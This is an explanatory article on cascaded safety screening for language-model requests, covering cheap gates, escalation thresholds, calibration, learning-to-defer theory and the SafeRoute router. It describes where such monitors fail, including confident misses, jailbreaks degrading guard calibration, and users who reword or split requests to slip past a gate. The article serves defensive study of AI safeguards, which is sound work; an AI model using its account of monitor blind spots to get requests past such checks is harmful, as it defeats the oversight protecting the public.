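# Training models to recognize risky requests and escalate them to stronger safeguards

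## What it means to escalate a request

Companies that run large language models screen users' requests because some users want help with weapons, fraud or break-ins. Checking every request thoroughly would be expensive and would slow every answer, so many systems start with a cheap check, called the gate, which scores each request and passes the suspicious ones to something stronger, called the second stage. Escalation means passing a request on to the second stage. The gate may be a small separate classifier, the model itself, or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model already handling the request. A cascade is a series of checks, ordered from cheapest to most expensive, in which each check passes on only some of the requests it receives.

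Suppose a user asks which component of a snake's venom makes blood pressure collapse, and how a laboratory would isolate it. The same question could come from a pharmacology student, a drug developer or a poisoner. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an announcement by the developer of the Claude models, gives a medical example: scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure.

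The gate reads the question and returns a score of 0.03, an estimated 3% chance that the request is harmful. The operator has set the gate to escalate any request that scores 0.02 or higher, so the question goes to the second stage, in this case a larger classifier that also reads the earlier conversation. If that conversation is an hour of coursework, the classifier lets the question through and the user notices at most a short delay. It blocks the request if the user has been asking about doses that a victim wouldn't notice.

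The gate can make two kinds of error. A miss is a harmful request that it does not escalate, and a false alarm is a harmless request that a check escalates or blocks. The usual measures are recall, the share of harmful requests that a check flags, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests it flags. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Operators who worry more about misses will deliberately flag a band of requests that are probably harmless, which could easily include the venom question. Anthropic calls this band a safety margin.

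Reading 0.03 as "a 3% chance" assumes that the gate is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 3% of the requests it scores at 0.03 turn out to be harmful. The standard measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts a model's verdicts into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the verdicts. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured ECE for nine guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Most were overconfident. WildGuard had the best average ECE on user prompts, at 14.4%. On prompts written to get past safeguards (jailbreaks), it still classified well, but its ECE rose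 to 34.9%. Newer designs do somewhat better. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, report 8.75% for their own guard against 13.84% for the widely used Qwen3Guard. A badly calibrated score may still rank requests in the right order, and an operator can then find a workable threshold by trial on labelled data. But the operator can't treat the score as a probability and weigh it against the size of the possible harm.

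### Difficulty and risk

A request may warrant escalation because it is difficult, meaning the gate is likely to misjudge it, or because it is risky, meaning a wrong answer would do serious harm. These reasons are easy to confuse, but either can apply without the other.

| | A mistake does little harm | A mistake does serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to judge** | "Rewrite this meeting note" | An open request for instructions to make a nerve agent |
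| **Hard to judge** | A joke that may or may not be an insult | The snake venom question |

The meeting note needs no second check, and the gate can block the nerve agent request by itself. The joke and the venom question are about equally hard to judge, but only the venom question clearly justifies a resource-intensive second check.

Many cascades escalate requests only when they are hard to classify. GuardChain, the pipeline in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), is one example. Each of its stages can block a prompt, allow it or escalate it, and a stage escalates only when its score is within 0.15 of its decision boundary. With a boundary at 0.5, such a rule would allow the venom question, since a score of 0.03 amounts to 97% confidence that the request is harmless. A rule that escalates any score above 0.02 would escalate it. The right threshold depends on how serious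 each kind of error is.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) argue in *RADE* that a router, the component that chooses which of several models answers a request, should weigh the consequence of an error as well as its probability. They would also treat the gravest harms as hard limits that the system may not trade for convenience. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), a guide to cutting computing bills, likewise describes risk as "a policy decision about acceptable failure cost" rather than an estimate of difficulty. This seems right, but it means that an operator cannot learn from any amount of data about a model's errors how much a poisoning matters compared with a thousand annoyed students.

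A model's confidence in its own answer is an even poorer guide to risk, because a capable model might be quite sure how to make the nerve agent. In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of how language models decline to answer, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) therefore separate two grounds for declining, low confidence and conflict with human values, and note that confidence is a poor measure of the second. Almost all of the 34 models in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) were as confident in their clinically dangerous wrong answers as in their correct ones.

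Difficulty doesn't even determine whether escalation will help. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, point out that handing a question to a larger model helps only when the small model fails and the large one succeeds. On the hardest questions, both fail. On a set of school mathematics problems, difficulty predicted useful handovers barely better than chance, with a score of 0.522 where chance is 0.5. Likewise, escalating the venom question may only cause delay if the second stage has no more information about the user than the gate had.

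### Confident errors

A gate that escalates only when its confidence is low will miss its confident errors, because nothing in its output distinguishes them from correct answers. For example, Pishehvar and colleagues' main signal is disagreement among repeated answers from the same model, and a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times shows no disagreement.

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) measured how often confident errors prevent escalation. They studied Jev, a commercial judge that estimates the probability that a model's response is harmful. Their set-up sends a response to a second judge whenever Jev's confidence is below 0.93. Jev is very well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.4%, but it passed 30 of the 267 responses that human annotators had labelled harmful (11.2%) as safe with confidence of 0.93 or more, so the second judge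 never received them. A well-calibrated judge can still make such errors because calibration is averaged over all responses, and a few dozen confident errors barely change the average. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut the share of harmful responses missed this way to 1.9%, but increased the share of all responses sent to the second judge from 19.4% to 63%.

A second judge would not necessarily have caught the 30 either. Llama-Guard-3, an open guard model, confidently missed 15 of the same responses when Lee and colleagues let it escalate at the same rate. If the errors were unrelated, about three would have overlapped. In a separate human audit, the language models they tried as judges, some of them frontier models, caught at most one of ten confident misses. The experiment concerns responses rather than requests, so the percentages may not carry over, but the mechanism does because it depends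 only on escalating by confidence.

*Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) distinguishes ambiguous cases, which lie close to the classifier's boundary, from novel ones, which lie far from anything in its training data. A gate that tests separately for novelty can escalate an unfamiliar request even when its harm score is low. This is only a partial remedy, because a familiar-looking request with a hidden purpose would still pass both the harm and novelty tests.

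### What a stronger safeguard can be

Operators use at least five kinds of stronger safeguard behind a gate, and not all of them involve a more capable model. They protect against different things.

A gate can escalate a request to a better judge, which checks again whether the request is risky, using more computation or more context. This is mainly useful for undoing false alarms. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) shows why a gate that uses little computation needs this second check. The study's main probes, at thresholds carried over from other data, blocked most of the harmless requests that shared a topic with harmful ones. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find conversations in which a model's output could have substantial real-world consequences. At a 1% false-positive rate, their best probe found only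 43% of these conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model they tried. Neither figure is good enough for a check that blocks users directly. A probe used as a first filter can run at a false-positive rate of 20–40% and find far more of these conversations, because a false alarm then only uses some extra computation.

Escalating a request can mean having a more careful model answer it rather than judge it. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI announced that it would send ChatGPT conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model, which follows safety guidelines more consistently. The danger in these conversations is a clumsy or harmful reply to someone with a legitimate need, and blocking that person would also be a failure.

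A flagged request can also be answered by a different model, usually a weaker one. This is called a fallback, and it limits what a malicious user can gain even when no check can establish intent. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the weaker Opus 5 now answers many toxicology questions sent to Fable models, and the venom question might well be one of them. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement for suspicious hacking-related traffic. A fallback accomplishes little if the weaker model can also give dangerous help, and it would be a poor way to respond to a person in distress.

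A human reviewer can weigh intent and circumstances that automated systems tend to miss. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained staff who assess flagged accounts in context, including patterns that appear only across several conversations. However, human review is slow and costly, and it usually happens after the model has replied.

An account restriction, such as a ban or a demand for proof of identity, takes effect on the user's next request. It is the natural response to a user who rewords a refused question until the gate misses it, or who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces. But it makes a false alarm much more harmful, because an innocent user may lose access to the service altogether.

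### Where the methods come from

Techniques for deciding when to hand over a request come from three literatures. In the oldest, C. K. Chow studied classifiers with a "reject option", which lets them decline a case for a fixed penalty, in papers from 1957 and 1970. This work led to selective prediction, which pairs a predictor with a rule for declining cases it is likely to get wrong, and studies the trade-off between the share of cases answered and the error rate on those answers. Learning to defer, which *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) dates to 2018, also takes into account the decision-maker who takes over. Training counts the human expert's errors as well as the model's, so that the system hands over the cases on which the expert does better. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) contrasts this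 with selective classification, which assumes no expert downstream. Cascades, the third approach, were first developed to save computation. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), which applies them to safety monitoring, builds on a computer vision system from 2001 and on neural networks from 2016 that stop early on easy inputs. FrugalGPT later popularized cascades as a way to spend less on language models. The standard versions of all three approaches measure errors or costs on cases drawn from a fixed source, and none was originally designed for users who deliberately word their requests so that the system misjudges them.

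### A worked example

Harmful requests are rare, which strongly affects a cascade's results. Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 requests are harmful. The gate catches 95 of them and also flags 5% of the harmless requests. Of the requests that reach it, the second stage catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Requests received | Gate escalates | Second stage blocks | User gets a normal answer |
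|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 | about 85 | about 15 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 49,995 | about 500 | about 999,400 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 50,090 | about 585 | about 999,415 |

If the gate alone blocked everything it flags, it would block nearly 50,000 harmless requests. The second stage alone, at the same error rates, would stop 90 harmful requests and block about 10,000 harmless ones, and it would have to process twenty times as much traffic as it does in the cascade. The cascade stops four or five fewer harmful requests than the second stage alone, but it also blocks about 9,500 fewer harmless ones.

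The second stage can't stop harmful requests that the gate misses. Because the gate misses five, even a flawless second stage would stop only 95 of the 100. To catch more, the gate has to flag more requests, including harmless ones. If it had to flag 20% of harmless requests to catch 99 harmful ones, the cascade would stop about 89 harmful requests, but it would escalate four times as many requests as before and wrongly block about 2,000.

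Nearly all the requests the gate escalates are harmless. Even with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, only 95 of the 50,090 escalated requests are harmful, about one in 527. About six in seven of the requests that the second stage blocks are also harmless. Computer security researchers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson showed that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for a detector of rare intrusions. The problem often doesn't show up in test results, because test sets tend to contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, warns that precision (the share of flags that are correct) on such a balanced set reveals little about how many flags will be wrong when harm is rare.

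*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measures the effect. One detector ranked attacked runs of an AI agent above other runs 88% of the time. When 2% of runs were attacked, it still produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one, and when 0.1% were attacked, its precision fell to 0.4%. Precision also depended on the kind of harmless run. At the 2% rate, it was 11.7% when all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them resembled attacks.

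The second stage's 1% error rate in the worked example is probably too optimistic if it was measured on ordinary traffic, because the only harmless requests that reach that stage are ones the gate flagged as suspicious. At 5%, the second stage would wrongly block about 2,500 requests to stop the same 85.

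## Theory: when passing a request on is the right decision

In the simplest version of the problem, there is no second stage, and a classifier either answers or declines. A wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, and declining carries a fixed penalty c, which is less than 1. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best policy, now known as Chow's rule, which is to decline whenever the chance of error is greater than c or, equivalently, whenever the most likely label has a probability below 1 − c. This rule picks the option with the smaller expected penalty, which is the chance of error for answering and c for declining.

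The gate scored the snake venom question from the previous section at 0.03, so "harmless" is the more likely label and has a 3% chance of being wrong. Chow's rule escalates the question if c is 0.02 and lets it through if c is 0.1. It would treat a joke with a 3% chance of being an insult the same way, because it assigns every error a loss of 1.

Chow also showed that the error rate follows from the rejection rate. As c falls, the classifier declines more cases, and those it starts to decline when c drops below 0.02 have a 2% chance of error. Counting the newly declined cases at each value of c is therefore enough to calculate the expected errors without any labels. This works only if the estimated probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when they contain errors, Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off,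 and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

### Taking the second decision-maker into account

A fixed penalty for declining doesn't account for who handles the case afterwards. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that looks for melanoma and is bad at recognizing unpigmented tumours. Chow's rule would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should keep them despite its uncertainty.

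Their learning-to-defer loss therefore replaces the fixed cost with the errors of whoever takes over. This literature calls the second decision-maker the "expert", even when it is another model. For each training case, the system pays

(1 − s) × (model's loss) + s × (expert's loss + γ)

where s is 1 if the model hands the case over and 0 if it doesn't, and γ is a fixed charge for each handover. Madras and colleagues proved that if the expert's loss is the same on every case, this reduces to learning with a fixed cost of rejection, since a constant loss simply adds to the charge. Chow's setting is thus the special case of an expert who is equally reliable on everything.

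Mozannar and Sontag, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, extended the loss to any number of labels and derived the optimal rule for the case where every error costs 1 and handovers are free: defer when the expert is more likely to be right than the model. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, added a cost c for consulting the second model. The optimal rule is then to defer when

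P(second model is right) − P(first model is right) > c

Escalation is worthwhile only if the second stage's chance of being right about a request exceeds the gate's by more than c. Suppose c is 0.05. If the gate has a 60% chance of being right and the second stage has a 62% chance, escalation isn't worthwhile. If the figures are 90% and 99%, it is, even though the gate's confidence is much higher.

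The expert may also have information that the model lacks. Madras and colleagues allow for this by giving the second decision-maker extra data. In request screening, that data could be the earlier conversation or the account's history. The gate then has to predict, from the request alone, whether information it doesn't have will be enough to decide the case.

Mozannar and Sontag argue for training the classifier and the deferral rule together. In their example, the data contain two groups, the expert handles the larger one perfectly, and the classifier can only draw straight boundaries. A classifier trained by itself has to fit both groups and probably fits neither. A jointly trained one can ignore the group that the expert handles and do well on the other. Using the example of payment fraud, Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues point out in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) that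 this specialization makes the system fragile. The classifier is useless on the cases it hands over, so the system can't decide them when the reviewers are unavailable. This seems a serious drawback for a safety gate, because the cases it never learned to judge may be the most dangerous.

### Turning the rule into a training objective

The optimal rule depends on true probabilities, which are unknown, so training has to approximate it from examples, each consisting of a case, its correct label and the expert's answer. Directly minimizing the number of errors the whole system makes is difficult. The error count changes in whole-number steps, so gradient-based training has no slope to follow. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) also notes that the exact problem is NP-hard (roughly, computationally intractable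 in general) even in simple settings.

Researchers therefore minimize a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if whatever minimizes it also minimizes the expected number of errors. This guarantee is for the ideal case in which the model can represent any function and training finds the true minimum.

Mozannar and Sontag built the first consistent surrogate for more than two labels by treating "defer" as one more label. An ordinary classifier often ends in a softmax, a function that turns raw scores into shares that sum to 1, and training rewards it for giving a large share to the correct label. The new loss also rewards giving a large share to "defer" whenever the expert got the case right. A model that minimizes this loss defers exactly when the expert is more likely than the model to be right.

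Verma and Nalisnick (2022) found in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* that the same model can give badly wrong estimates of how reliable the expert is. Let q be the expert's chance of being right. The ordinary labels carry a total weight of 1 and "defer" carries a weight of q, so at the optimum "defer" receives a share of q/(1 + q). A share of d therefore implies q = d/(1 − d). A perfect expert should produce a share of one half, but the softmax allows higher shares, which give an estimated chance above 100% that the expert is right.

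Verma and Nalisnick simulated an expert on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. The expert was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% of the time on the rest. The softmax model's estimate of the expert's chance of being right was above 100% for 39.4% of the test images. Capping those estimates at 100% still left an expected calibration error (ECE) of 7.58%. When they replaced the softmax with separate yes-or-no classifiers, one for each label and one for the expert's correctness, the ECE fell to 3.01% without reducing accuracy.

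Cao and colleagues later showed that any loss in this family that treats "defer" just like the ordinary labels leads to the same unbounded estimates, so the softmax itself is not the cause. Exactly one label is correct, so the label probabilities must sum to 1, but the expert's accuracy is a separate quantity that can be high or low whatever the label. Their version keeps the softmax for the labels and estimates the expert's accuracy separately.

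So a model can escalate at the right moments and still give unusable estimates of how likely the second stage is to be right. This hardly matters when all errors are equally bad, but an operator who wants to multiply a probability by the size of a possible harm needs the estimates to be accurate.

### When the gate's own confidence is enough

Many cascades use a simpler rule and escalate whenever the first model's confidence is low. Jitkrittum and colleagues showed that this rule is optimal if the confidence reflects the first model's true chance of being right, and if ranking cases by that chance gives the same order as ranking them by the first model's advantage over the second. The two rankings agree if the second model is equally reliable on every case. The study also identifies three conditions under which this rule can fail (a specialist second model, noisy labels and distribution shift)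 and tests each with image classifiers.

A small general classifier could pass pictures to a second model, which had trained on every dog picture in ImageNet, a large photo collection, and a varying share of the other pictures. When the second model had trained on all the other pictures, escalating whenever the first model's confidence was low did about as well as a rule that compared both models' confidence. When it had trained on only 4% or 2% of them, and so specialized in dogs, escalating on low confidence sent it many pictures that it was bad at classifying.

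Safety systems may well use specialists as second stages. A classifier built to recognize biological weapons requests can do little with an ambiguous question about malware, but a gate that relies only on its own confidence would send the question there anyway. Sorting requests by topic first would mostly solve this. A second stage whose advantage depends on the available evidence is harder to handle, because a gate that reads only the request gives the venom question the same score whether or not the second stage has an earlier conversation to read.

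Jitkrittum and colleagues tested noisy labels by randomly labeling the training images from 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in another image collection. Neither model could learn those classes, so the first model had low confidence on their images and passed them to a second model that did no better.

Much of the label noise in request screening probably comes from disagreement about the rules. If annotators split evenly on whether a joke is an insult, a larger classifier trained on their labels can't resolve the question, and a clearer policy would help more than a second check. The venom question is uncertain because the user has a definite purpose that the request doesn't reveal, but more context could. A low confidence score doesn't distinguish between the two cases, though only the venom question is worth escalating.

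**Distribution shift.** Here both models were trained on 500 images of each common class and 50 of each rare one, and the test set had the same number of images from every class. The larger model did better on the rare classes, but using confidence alone to decide which images to pass on did not make full use of that difference.

This shift was mild because only the frequencies changed. Users of a deployed system also raise new subjects and find new ways to disguise requests. Jitkrittum and colleagues leave for future work the inputs that are unlike anything in the training data. A gate can be confidently wrong about such inputs and fail to escalate them. Of the three conditions, distribution shift probably matters most for safety screening, and the experiment probably understates its effect.

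Their remedy is a small additional network that learns, from the first model's outputs on held-out data, to predict how much better the second model will do. Versions of this network beat plain confidence under all three conditions, but it can overfit. When the second model had seen 8% of the non-dog pictures, its advantage became harder to predict, and one version of the network did well on its training data but poorly on new images. Overfitting would be a bigger problem in safety screening because the most informative examples, harmful requests that the gate misses and the second stage would catch, are rare. In the previous section's worked example, there are only four or five in a million requests.

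Experiments with language models support the same conclusion. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) found that two-model cascades improved average accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points across five benchmarks, compared with choosing a single model. In simulations with accurate confidence scores that reflected only whether the current model had answered correctly, allowing more than two models raised accuracy on four of the five benchmarks. A score that mostly reflects how hard a question is for every model is less useful, because later models also fail on the hardest questions.

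### A threshold for unequal costs

The rules so far give every error the same weight, whether it delays a student or helps a poisoner. Elkan explains in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) that when some errors are worse than others, it can be right to act on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. The same reasoning gives a threshold for escalation.

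Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, and define:

- L, the harm done if the system answers a harmful request
- r, the share of harmful requests that the second stage catches
- f, the share of harmless requests that it wrongly blocks
- B, the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless request
- c, the cost of running the second stage once, including the delay

If the gate lets the request through, the expected cost is pL. If the gate escalates it, the operator pays c in any case. The second stage may also miss a harmful request, at an expected cost of p(1 − r)L, or block a harmless one, at an expected cost of (1 − p)fB. Escalation is cheaper when

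c + p(1 − r)L + (1 − p)fB < pL

Collecting the terms that contain p gives

p > (fB + c) / (rL + fB)

The numerator is the cost of escalating a harmless request, and the denominator adds to it the net benefit of escalating a harmful one, rL − c.

Suppose L is 10,000, r is 0.9, f is 0.01, B is 10 and c is 0.1, so that one harmful answer is as bad as a thousand wrongful blocks. The threshold is then 0.2 divided by 9,000.1, or about 1 in 45,000, so the gate should escalate even a request that is 99.99% likely to be harmless.

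Medicine has used this formula for decades. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) sets two limits on the probability of disease. Below the lower limit, a doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without waiting for a test. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, state both limits in a form that carries over directly, with harm in place of disease, the second stage in place of the test, and blocking in place of treatment. The lower limit is the escalation threshold just derived. The upper limit, above which the gate should block a request without consulting the second stage, is

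p > ((1 − f)B − c) / ((1 − r)L + (1 − f)B)

With the same figures, this threshold is about 1 in 103. The venom question, at 3%, is above it, so the gate should block it outright. This seemingly harsh result follows from a second stage that lets through a tenth of harmful requests, each counted as a loss of 10,000. The table shows the effect of changing one figure at a time.

| Change | Escalate above | Block without a second check above |
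|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 45,000 | 1 in 103 |
| Second stage catches 99% (r = 0.99) | 1 in 49,500 | 1 in 11 |
| Second stage catches 50% (r = 0.5) | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 511 |
| Second stage wrongly blocks 5% (f = 0.05) | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 107 |
| Each check costs 5, as with a human reviewer (c = 5) | 1 in 1,765 | 1 in 206 |
| A harmful answer costs only 100 (L = 100) | 1 in 450 | 1 in 2 |

A better second stage hardly changes which requests are worth escalating but greatly reduces the number that the gate should block by itself. At a catch rate of 99%, the venom question goes to the second stage.

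The threshold also determines which of two gate settings is better in the worked example, where 1 request in 10,000 was harmful and the second stage had these same error rates. The gate could flag 5% of harmless requests and 95 of the 100 harmful ones, or 20% and 99. The wider setting escalates about 150,000 more harmless requests to reach four more harmful ones, or one in about 37,500. That rate is just above the threshold, so the wider setting is better. It prevents about 36,000 units of harm and adds a burden of about 30,000 units, half from running the checks and half from 1,500 wrongful blocks. Escalating the remaining 800,000 or so requests to reach the last harmful one would not be worthwhile.

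In that example, even the average request, at 1 in 10,000, is well above the threshold, so an operator without a gate should send everything to the second stage. A gate helps by identifying requests less than about a quarter as risky as the average, which can skip the second check. A gate could be good at recognizing obvious danger and still fail to identify these low-risk requests.

### Calibration at very small probabilities

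A gate that applies this threshold directly has to distinguish a risk of 1 in 20,000 from a risk of 1 in 100,000. Average measures of calibration, such as expected calibration error (ECE), barely change when a gate confuses the two. If a gate scores requests at 1 in 100,000 when their true risk is 1 in 20,000, it lets through requests that it should escalate, but the error adds at most 0.004 percentage points to its ECE. On traffic with one harmful request in 10,000, a gate that gave every request a score of zero would never escalate anything and would still have an ECE of only 0.01%.

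Training sets often contain a much higher proportion of harmful requests than real traffic does, which causes miscalibration that is easy to correct in principle. Elkan proved a formula for adjusting a probability to a new base rate, equivalent to multiplying the odds of harm by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. If a gate trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests gives a score of 0.5, the true probability in traffic with one harmful request in 10,000 is 1 in 10,000. The threshold of 1 in 45,000 corresponds to a moderate original score of about 0.18. But the formula assumes that both harmful and harmless requests in traffic resemble those in training. Jailbreaks violate that assumption, as do test sets filled with unusually suspicious harmless requests.

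Checking the result is harder still. To be 95% confident that requests with a given score are harmful less than once in 45,000, an operator would need to label about 135,000 of them and find no harmful ones. If the annotators made one mistake per thousand labels, about 135 of those labels would be wrong, far more than the three harmful requests expected if the true rate were one in 45,000. Fitting a threshold by trial on labelled data avoids some of these problems, but it is still difficult to estimate how many harmful requests fall below the threshold.

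### What the derivation assumes

The formula treats the costs as known. An operator can estimate c from computing bills and perhaps B from complaints or lost customers, but mostly has to rely on judgment for L. Elkan's newsletter answer *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001) describes methods for learning costs as well as probabilities from data. That can work for card fraud because the bank records the size of each loss, but no comparable record exists for attacks that a chatbot might have helped with.

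Ruggieri and Pugnana likewise note that the cost of declining a case is hard to define, and describe formulations that instead fix the share of cases declined or the acceptable error rate. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) does this for two-stage safety monitoring by having the operator choose either a budget for calls to the second stage or a level of safety to guarantee. This is practical, but the operator still makes the value judgment implicitly. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that every limit on the share of cases deferred corresponds to some cost of deferral. In the worked example, an operator who rejects the wider setting is acting as if a harmful answer were no worse than about 830 wrongful blocks.

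The derivation also assumes that the second stage is equally likely to catch any harmful request. Böttcher and Felder similarly assume that the errors of medical tests are unrelated once one knows whether the patient is ill, but they acknowledge that real test results may be correlated. Safety classifiers' errors are probably correlated too, since Lee and colleagues found that one judge also missed half of the cases that another confidently missed. If the second stage caught only 20% of the harmful requests that the gate scored near the threshold, the threshold would rise to 1 in 10,000.

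Human reviewers' limited time is a further problem. In the fraud example of Leitão and colleagues, analysts can review only about 5% of purchases, so the penalty for sending them one more should depend on what else is waiting. A fixed penalty per request ignores this. The analysts' decisions also limit what can be learned later, because no one finds out whether a declined purchase was fraudulent. Similarly, the second stage's error rates are hard to measure because no one can observe what a user would have done with the answer to a blocked request.

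Finally, the derivation assumes no adversary. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* explicitly states the usual condition that requests come independently from one fixed distribution. A score of 1 in 100,000 can then describe how often similar requests are harmful. The score no longer describes this once attackers learn to produce requests that receive it, and Leitão and colleagues warn that fraudsters change their methods in response to detection.

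Recent research relaxes some of these assumptions. *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) describes methods for consulting several experts on one case and for defending deferral rules against manipulated inputs, as well as unfinished work on experts whose availability changes. It also lists as an open problem that even consistent surrogates can lead to poor solutions when the model can't represent the ideal rule.

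*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a model that can escalate partway through an answer, instead of deciding once before it begins. The model keeps estimating its chance of success as it writes, and hands over to a stronger model when that seems worthwhile. For safety screening, the model would have to estimate harm instead of success.

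## How escalation decisions are trained and thresholds set

To build a gate, developers label a set of requests, train a model to predict the labels, adjust its scores to be closer to probabilities, and choose the score at which escalation starts. The labels need the most care, because the later steps can't fix a gate trained to predict the wrong thing.

### Two kinds of label

One way to train the escalation gate is to label each request as harmful or harmless, so that the gate learns to estimate risk. The other is to run both the small and large checks on every example and label it positive only when the small check is wrong and the large one is right. The gate then learns to predict when the large check will correct the small one, which is close to the optimal rule of Jitkrittum and colleagues when all errors are equally bad.

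| Request | Small check | Large check | Label for "harmful" | Label for "only the large check is right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open request for a nerve agent | Right | Right | Yes | No |
| Harmless question about a violent game | Wrong | Right | No | Yes |
| Disguised request that the small check misses | Wrong | Right | Yes | Yes |
| Disguised request that both checks miss | Wrong | Wrong | Yes | No |

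The last row is the most worrying because a dangerous request that both checks miss gets the same negative label as "Rewrite this meeting note", so a gate trained on the second kind of label learns to let it through. That makes sense if the large classifier is the only second stage, since escalating the request would not change the outcome, but it is a mistake if an available human reviewer would have recognized the danger.

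### SafeRoute

*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) trained a gate on the second kind of label. The small check was Llama-Guard-3-1B and the large one was Llama-Guard-3-8B, open guard models with about one and eight billion parameters. In one training example, a user asks for the quickest way to dispose of a body in the video game *Hitman*. The small model classified the exchange as harmful and the large one correctly classified it as safe, so the example received a positive label.

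The large model was right and the small model wrong on just 89 of the 1,689 examples (5.27%) in the test part of WildGuardMix, a collection of labelled prompts and responses. A perfect router that used the large model's verdict for exactly those 89 and the small model's for the rest would reach an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.815, compared with 0.670 for the small model alone and 0.709 for the large one. The precision and recall figures imply that 67 of the small model's 89 errors were false alarms and 22 were misses, so a gate trained on labels like these will mostly learn to correct false alarms.

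To get more positive examples, Lee and colleagues used another language model to paraphrase each training example seven times, then labelled the paraphrases by running both guards on them. They also filled each training batch with roughly equal numbers of positive and negative examples. The router is a small network that takes the small guard's internal representation of the text as input, so it adds little computation. Its loss is binary cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the router gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and rises to 4.6 when it is 0.01.

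Training on balanced batches inflates the scores. If cases that benefit from escalation make up 5.27% of real cases but half of each batch, Elkan's base-rate correction shows that a score of 0.5 corresponds to about a 5% chance of benefiting. SafeRoute's threshold is 0.5, so it escalates roughly every case that is more likely than average to benefit. It escalated 19.7% of cases across six test sets.

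The average F1 score rose from 0.672 for the small model to 0.755, about the same as running the large model on everything. But F1 doesn't show which errors the cascade corrected. On WildGuardMix, false alarms fell from 89 to about 34, while the number of harmful cases caught also fell slightly, from 187 of 282 to about 182. The large model is more lenient on this data and catches only 175. With Granite-Guardian-3-8B as the second stage, the same method raised recall on WildGuardMix from 66% to 71%. An operator who is mainly worried about misses should therefore check that the second stage has higher recall than the gate, since a larger model doesn't always. Weighting misses more heavily in the loss would also help, because SafeRoute's labels don't distinguish misses from false alarms.

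The study also compares SafeRoute with rules that escalate when the small model is uncertain. SafeRoute had an average F1 of 0.50 at identifying the cases that only the large model gets right, against 0.35 for the plain uncertainty rule. Lee and colleagues explain that even a perfectly calibrated small model's confidence doesn't show whether the large model would be right. The argument is sound, but they tested each rule at a single cut-off, and some of the gap may come from the choice of cut-offs.

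Labels of this kind are also specific to the two models and the input format used to compute them, so an operator who updates either model will need to relabel the data and retrain the router. The first version of the experiment computed many of its labels from faulty inputs, which had the word "None" in place of a missing response. The main conclusions held after a complete re-run.

### Teaching the answering model to hand over

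Developers can train the answering model to signal doubt instead of adding a router. In *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2024) taught models to end each answer with one of two markers, "confident" or "unconfident". They had the model answer the training questions, attached "confident" to its correct answers and "unconfident" to its wrong ones, and trained it on the result. They did not train it to produce the text of the wrong answers, so it learned to mark errors without learning to repeat them. The confidence score is the probability of the "confident" marker divided by the combined probability of both markers.

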